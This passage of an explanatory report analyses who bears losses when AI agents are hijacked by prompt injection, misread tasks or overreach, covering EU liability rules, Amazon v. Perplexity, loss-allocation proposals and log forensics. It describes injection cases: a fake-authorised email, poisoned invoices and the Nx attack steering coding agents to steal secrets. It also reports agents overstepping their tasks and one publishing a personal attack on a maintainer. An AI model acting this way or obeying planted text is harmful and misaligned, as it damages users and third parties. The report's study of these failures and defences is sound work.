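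These terms bind only people who accept them. Yao describes a software maintainer who reported in February 2026 that an autonomous coding agent had published a personal attack after the maintainer rejected its code. The operator had not reviewed the post. No contract capped what the maintainer could claim from the agent's provider, and reputational damage is not purely financial. It can therefore be easier for an outsider to claim from the provider than for a paying customer.

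### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes some of these obstacles. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026 and treats software, including software that runs in the cloud, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms.

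The directive covers only certain kinds of harm:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that are not used for professional purposes.

The list does not include purely financial loss, so the directive would not help the user recover the money in case B, C or D. It could help a user whose agent was asked to tidy a folder and deleted the family photographs. The provider would owe the cost of restoring them, although a user with a free backup might have no loss to claim. The directive would not cover a business database like the one PocketOS lost. It also may not cover a private inbox that its owner sometimes uses for work, because the exception for professional data, unlike the one for property, is not limited to data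 used only for work.

If a stranger's hidden text caused the agent to delete the photographs, the stranger's part would not reduce what the provider owed. If the agent instead sent copies to the stranger, it would not have destroyed or corrupted anything, so the user would have to rely on data protection law.

A manufacturer has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence is little use in a claim over prompt injection, which the industry already knows about. The provider would do better to argue that nobody is entitled to expect complete immunity, so an agent with good safeguards is not defective. The published attack success rates would then be evidence of what users are entitled to expect.

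### *Amazon v. Perplexity*: a guest of the user but not the platform

Unlike the bank discussed so far, which accepted the connection, a platform may have tried to keep the agent out. Before Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to label the assistant's visits in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block them. The assistant had customers' permission to enter their accounts but did not have Amazon's.

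Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In its complaint, which Educated Guesswork quotes, Amazon objected that agents can act inside private customer accounts and create risks there. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon's store while the case continued.

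On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set that order aside. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system, and held that only a person can do so. The decision depended on how Comet works, which Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out:

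1. The browser on the user's computer loads a page from Amazon.
2. The assistant sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers.
3. Those servers send back instructions for using the page.
4. The assistant carries them out in the user's browser.

Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's, so the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

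Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the agent.

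The ruling does not decide who pays when an agent causes a loss. The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open tort claims such as negligence. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that Perplexity may still face other claims. In comments below the article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks how the decision affects Perplexity's users, since a footnote preserves Amazon's right to regulate them through its terms. If the user is the one accessing Amazon's store, any breach of those terms may also be the user's.

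The reasoning may not extend to agents that run on their provider's computers. A dot's browser runs there, so OpenAI's machines contact the website directly. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid such connections, and Goldman expects courts to examine more closely what each provider does. This could push providers towards the legally safest design, even if another protects users better.

Suppose a hijacked agent orders an $1,800 laptop from a store that bans agents and has it delivered to a fraudster. The store has a good argument against bearing the loss, because it tried to avoid this risk. Its argument is weaker if it recognised the agent and took the order anyway. A provider that disguises its agent deprives the store of the chance to refuse the order, and should take over any share of the loss that the store could have prevented.

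### Who should decide whether the agent may enter

*Delegation Rights* compares three rules for when a platform may exclude a user's agent, the question behind the Amazon dispute. Under Platform Control, the platform may exclude any agent. Under User Control, account holders may use an agent for anything they could do by hand. Under Certified Delegation, the platform must admit an agent that meets set requirements and may refuse any other.

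*Delegation Rights* models the user, the provider and the platform as each investing in making the agent useful and then bargaining over the gains. It divides the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across every order in which the three could join.

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a platform's veto matters. Suppose the agent creates $60 of value a year, but only if all three parties cooperate. Each party's share is $20. Now suppose the law stops the platform from blocking the agent, and the user and provider can obtain $48 without its cooperation. The platform adds $12 when it joins last, which happens in two of the six possible orders, and nothing otherwise:

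(12 + 12) / 6 = $4

Under User Control, the user and the provider get $28 each. If the provider must spend $24 adapting its agent to the platform before the bargaining starts, it will do so under User Control but not under Platform Control, where it would lose $4. The platform's veto can therefore prevent a useful agent from being built.

User Control has a different problem. Some of the harm from a careless agent falls on the platform or on other people, so the provider invests too little in safety. Certified Delegation is meant to solve both problems by making access depend on verifiable requirements, such as explicit and revocable authorisation, audit records, rate limits, and collecting no more data than necessary. The paper's simulations favour this arrangement, but they are illustrative and do not estimate the effects in any real dispute.

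Certification would also make it easier to allocate losses, because the audit records would supply the evidence that the user in case B needs. But if providers pay for certificates, the certifier must be liable for careless ones, because otherwise it has a strong incentive to approve every provider.

### Four rules for cases B, C and D

The table applies four possible rules to the bill-paying cases. The rules are proposals for who should ultimately bear the loss, regardless of what a bank must refund first by statute. The relying party is the bank. In case C, the utility must return the overpayment, so the remaining loss is any cost of being short of money, such as an overdraft fee. In case D, the loss is mainly lost interest.

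| Rule | B: fraudulent invoice | C: misread water bill | D: payment from savings | Behaviour it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User pays | User loses $1,800 | User pays the fee | User loses the interest | Granting narrow permissions, or avoiding agents |
| Provider pays | Provider repays $1,800 | Provider pays the fee | Provider pays the interest | Better safeguards, but less care by users |
| Relying party pays | Bank repays $1,800 | Bank pays the fee | Bank pays the interest | Checking payments, or blocking agents |
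| Shares follow control | Mostly the provider | Mostly the provider | User, if the agent offered a choice of accounts | Each party taking the precautions it controls |

Making the user pay is a simple rule, and the banks' new terms are moving toward it. It suits case D when the agent asked which accounts it could use and the user ticked both, because nobody else could have known that savings were off limits. It suits case B badly, because a user can cap payments or list approved billers but cannot improve the model or judge how well it resists an attack.

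If the provider covers the loss, every user in effect buys insurance through the subscription. An average hijack loss of $1.80 per user a year would add 15 cents to each monthly bill. The provider would also have good reason to compare each water bill with earlier ones, which would catch most errors like case C. But a dishonest user could send their own agent a poisoned invoice and claim the money back, and people who run OpenClaw themselves may have no company to claim from.

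Banks are well placed to stop suspicious payments because they see many customers and can recognise an account that has received other stolen money. However, making them pay for every loss would give them a strong reason to exclude agents, which several have already begun to do. It would also make the bank in case D pay for the loss even though nobody had told it about the preference involved.

Fixed shares can weaken everyone's incentive to prevent a loss, even though sharing it sounds fairer. Suppose the provider and the bank each bear 90 cents of the $1.80. The provider will not spend $1.20 on the confirmation that would have prevented the whole loss. Shares work better when they depend on which precaution was missing. A provider that omitted the confirmation would then bear the full $1.80, unless the bank had also ignored a warning of its own.

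Working out who failed to do what could easily cost more than $1,800 in lawyers' fees, so small losses need default rules. The provider should pay for a hijack unless it can show that the bank ignored a clear warning or the user had turned off a protection. It should also pay for a misdirection, minus any overpayment the recipient has returned. The provider should bear the loss from an overreach if the agent never let the user exclude the account or file concerned. The user should bear it if the agent offered that choice and the user granted access anyway. These defaults put the burden of proof on the provider, which usually holds the log.

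## Arguments for and against a separate category

Default rules for small losses only work if someone can say whether an agent was hijacked, misread its task or overreached, and few incident schemes sort losses that way. The case for giving these losses a category of their own has five premises:

1. They share a cause that breaches and malfunctions lack: the agent exercised valid authority against the principal's wishes.
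2. That cause calls for different controls, such as narrower grants of access and confirmation of risky acts.
3. Rules that ask only whether an act was authorised treat similar losses differently.
4. Investigators can establish afterwards whose instruction the agent followed.
5. The benefit of another category exceeds its cost.

No single author defends all five. Arguments below without a named source are the text's own reasoning.

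### An old problem under a new name

One objection to the first premise is that security engineers already have names for this kind of failure. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to Meta's support assistant and argues that every agent built on a language model is one by construction. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) instead compares prompt injection to social engineering and declines to treat it as "a separate or entirely new class of problem". It likens an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds and whom some customers will try to mislead.

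Both names fit hijacks well. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email reads like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring and tells the assistant it has "full authorization" to retrieve employee profiles. In testing, the attack worked half the time.

But neither name covers a misread water bill or a payment from the wrong account, because nobody deceived the agent. Even for hijacks, the older remedies fit poorly. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C passes on a rule for limiting the damage, which is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it is processing. An agent reading a stranger's invoice would then have no power over the bank account, so it could not pay the invoice even if it was legitimate.

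*Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) gives reasons not to equate a deceived agent with a deceived colleague. An employer can question and discipline a colleague who approves a bad payment, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless someone has designed the system to assign responsibility. Colleagues also tend to show when they are unsure, while an agent sounds much the same either way.

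Ordinary malfunctions are a bigger problem for the premise, since a faulty conventional program also uses valid authority against its owner's wishes. The premise is true only in a narrower form: in a delegation failure, the agent misuses valid authority because of how it interpreted a request, a document or the limits of its task.

### Whether hijack and misdirection belong together

A filter that looks for hidden instructions will not help an agent read a water bill correctly, so it may seem odd to group the two failures together. The design of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, offers evidence for and against grouping them.

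Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why the agent might do something dangerous: it may be overeager, make an honest mistake, follow a planted instruction or pursue a goal of its own. The first three correspond roughly to overreach, misdirection and hijack. Anthropic uses one filter to scan incoming text for planted instructions, which helps only against hijacks. A second filter compares each risky action with what the user asked for, and can block it whatever the cause. This filter never receives the files and web pages the agent has read, so text planted in them cannot influence it directly.

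The three kinds therefore share one important control, which justifies grouping them. They still need separate labels within the group because other controls suit only one kind.

The shared control let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. In one example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which doesn't clearly permit overwriting the project's history.

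Asking the user to confirm risky actions may work even less well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Ordinary users may do better, since the testers were not working on their own projects and Anthropic was defending a change to its product.

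People seem to consider a few substantial questions more carefully than a stream of small ones. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents, though some of the rejected plans may simply be bad. A bill-paying agent that asked only before paying someone new might get a considered answer.

Narrower grants limit both what an agent can do by mistake and what a thief can do with a stolen token, so they aren't specific to delegation failures. Many grants could be narrower. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports a survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 74% of whom said that agents often receive more access than necessary. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey.

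The second premise is therefore too strong. Breaches and delegation failures share many controls but call for different priorities. To guard against theft, a company should first make tokens useless to anyone who copies them, whereas the first step against delegation failures should be to limit what the agent can do with a working token.

### The missing check and who gets the blame

Under American rules on bank transfers, a user might lose $50 if hidden text makes an agent reveal its token, but could lose $1,800 if the same text makes the agent pay. A defender of those rules could answer that people should be responsible for anyone they let into their accounts. That is reasonable when a customer lends a debit card to a brother, whom the customer knows and can question. In case B, however, the user chose the agent but neither chose nor could see the fraudster's instruction.

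A more awkward objection is that the word "delegation" draws attention to the user's decision to grant access and away from the vendor's faulty product. Stack Overflow's article on the Instagram takeovers blames a missing check that the person asking owned the account, and says two lines of code would fix it. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* similarly objects that comparing prompt injection to social engineering "shifts responsibility onto users" for a technical flaw that OpenAI should fix.

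The missing check explains the Meta case well, and applying the label there would not have meant blaming the victims, because Meta was the principal. But the missing check doesn't explain case B. Stack Overflow's fix checks whether the person behind the session owns the account. In case B that person does, so the agent would pass the check and pay the fraudster.

The Decoder's complaint is harder to dismiss. In household banking the user is the principal, so a bank could cite the word "delegation" as an admission that the customer handed over control. The category should therefore describe what happened without assigning fault, and each entry should name who could have supplied the missing safeguard, so that a vendor's omission is recorded.

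### Whether logs can show whose instruction it was

Investigators often start with poor records. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's activity from a person's, and 31% let agents operate under human identities.

With a full log, they can do much better. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, describe a program that starts from a harmful action and works backwards:

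1. It reconstructs which piece of information led to each of the agent's steps.
2. It marks the steps that the user's request did not cover.
3. It follows the marked steps back to the first one.
4. If that step began with outside content, such as a web page, the program reports a prompt injection. If not, the agent may have misunderstood its task.

This is close to the distinction between a hijack and a misdirection. In tests on 600 successful attacks, mixed with logs from five months of ordinary work, the program found the exact line where the planted text had entered in an average of 94.17% of the attacks.

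However, every attack in that test was a real hijack. On 100 logs without an attack, Yao and colleagues measured how often the program wrongly marked a legitimate step (3.5%), but did not test whether it would blame an outsider for the agent's own mistake. An insurer would need to know how often the program wrongly blames an outsider before refusing or paying a claim. The program also relies on records of the agent's reasoning, which many companies may not have.

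*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is less encouraging. In 694 simulated banking runs, fixed rules about what the user had authorised left 277 unresolved. In a separate test on 64 cases from these runs, two AI models had to identify which earlier record an agent had cited as the basis for an action. The agents had cited records by short labels such as "in-3", and the researchers sometimes withheld the table that linked labels to records. In 28 cases, the answer depended on that table. Without it, the model Sonnet still named a source in 26 of those cases, and 22 of its answers happened to be right. A company that has to prove its claim should keep the table in its logs, because it cannot rely on a correct guess.

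Vendors can improve the records. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, business customers can now retrieve prompts, responses and tool activity together for each session. The service is still in beta and excludes sessions run through several other cloud companies.

The fourth premise holds for agents with good logs but fails for many others, so any category needs an "undetermined" value. For example, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of OpenClaw, sorts actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started itself, and those whose origin is indeterminate.

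### What a new category would cost

Insurers could use a clear definition to exclude delegation failures as easily as to cover them. They can already exclude them without one, since Berkley's exclusion removes cover for almost any use of AI. With a narrower term, an insurer could exclude hijacks and still cover misread bills. But a company with an older computer fraud policy has a good argument that the policy covers a hijack, at least where courts follow *American Tooling*, and a precise exclusion would end that argument.

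Claims handlers and database staff would also need training, and a fall in recorded breaches might only mean that people were filing the same events elsewhere. The benefit is difficult to estimate because current databases cannot count delegation failures reliably. The fifth premise is therefore the weakest, though it is more plausible if the change is inexpensive and easy to reverse.

### Three designs and a mixed case

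A database or insurer could create a new top-level class alongside breach and malfunction. It could instead keep its existing classes and add a tag with the values hijack, misdirection, overreach and undetermined. Or it could add no label and only keep better records of the agent's access, its purpose and the source of its instructions.

An event that is both a breach and a delegation failure is a good test of the case for a separate category. Suppose a thief steals the token that the bill-paying agent's app uses to show that messages come from the user, then tells the agent to send $1,800 to a new account. The agent pays with its own bank token, which nobody has stolen. The theft of the app's token is a breach, while the payment is a hijack, which is a form of delegation failure.

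Such cases are realistic. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, since repaired, that could leak a token for the agent's control system when a user clicked a malicious link. An attacker could then connect to that system, change its settings and carry out privileged actions. GitLab filed the flaw under an existing class for resources exposed to the wrong parties, which covers the leak but not what an attacker might then tell the agent to do.

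In August 2025, attackers stole the token that Nx, a software project, used to publish its programming tools, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. Altered versions of the tools prompted AI coding agents on developers' machines to search for passwords and keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *Npm Package Hijacked to Steal Data and Crypto via AI-Powered Malware* reports that a script then uploaded the results to public pages under the victims' accounts. This attack also combined a breach with a hijack, although the stolen token belonged to Nx and the hijacked agents belonged to its users.

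| Design | Entry for the stolen app token | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| New top-level class | Breach or delegation failure | Simple to count | Hides half of the event |
| Tag on existing classes | Breach, tagged "hijack" | Keeps both halves | Staff may skip the tag |
| Better records only | Breach, with the thief named as the source of the instruction | No dispute over labels | Each user of the data must sort the cases again |

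A database with a new top-level class could avoid choosing between classes by recording two events, but it might then count one $1,800 loss twice. Staff who filed an event as a delegation failure might also assume they did not have to report it as a personal data breach, although the GDPR can require a report in either case.

Any design needs better records, because nobody can apply the tag without them, but records alone are not enough. Shi and DiFranzo warn that keeping a trace can replace accountability if users are left to check what happened when it is too late to intervene. Logs also have to be sorted before anyone can count the failures they record.

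The tag is the best of the three designs. It takes little work to add, it doesn't change earlier statistics, and a database can drop it if two people independently tagging the same record seldom choose the same value. If delegation failures later proved common among tagged records and rarely involved a breach, a top-level class would be easier to justify.

The stolen app token should still be classed mainly as a "breach", because the usual protections against a hijack would do little. If the agent asked for confirmation in the same app, the thief would answer. AgentTracer assumes that an attacker cannot alter the user's request, so it would probably treat the thief's message as genuine and not flag the payment. The best evidence would be the provider's record of who had signed in, and the surest protection would be a token that did not work on the thief's computer.
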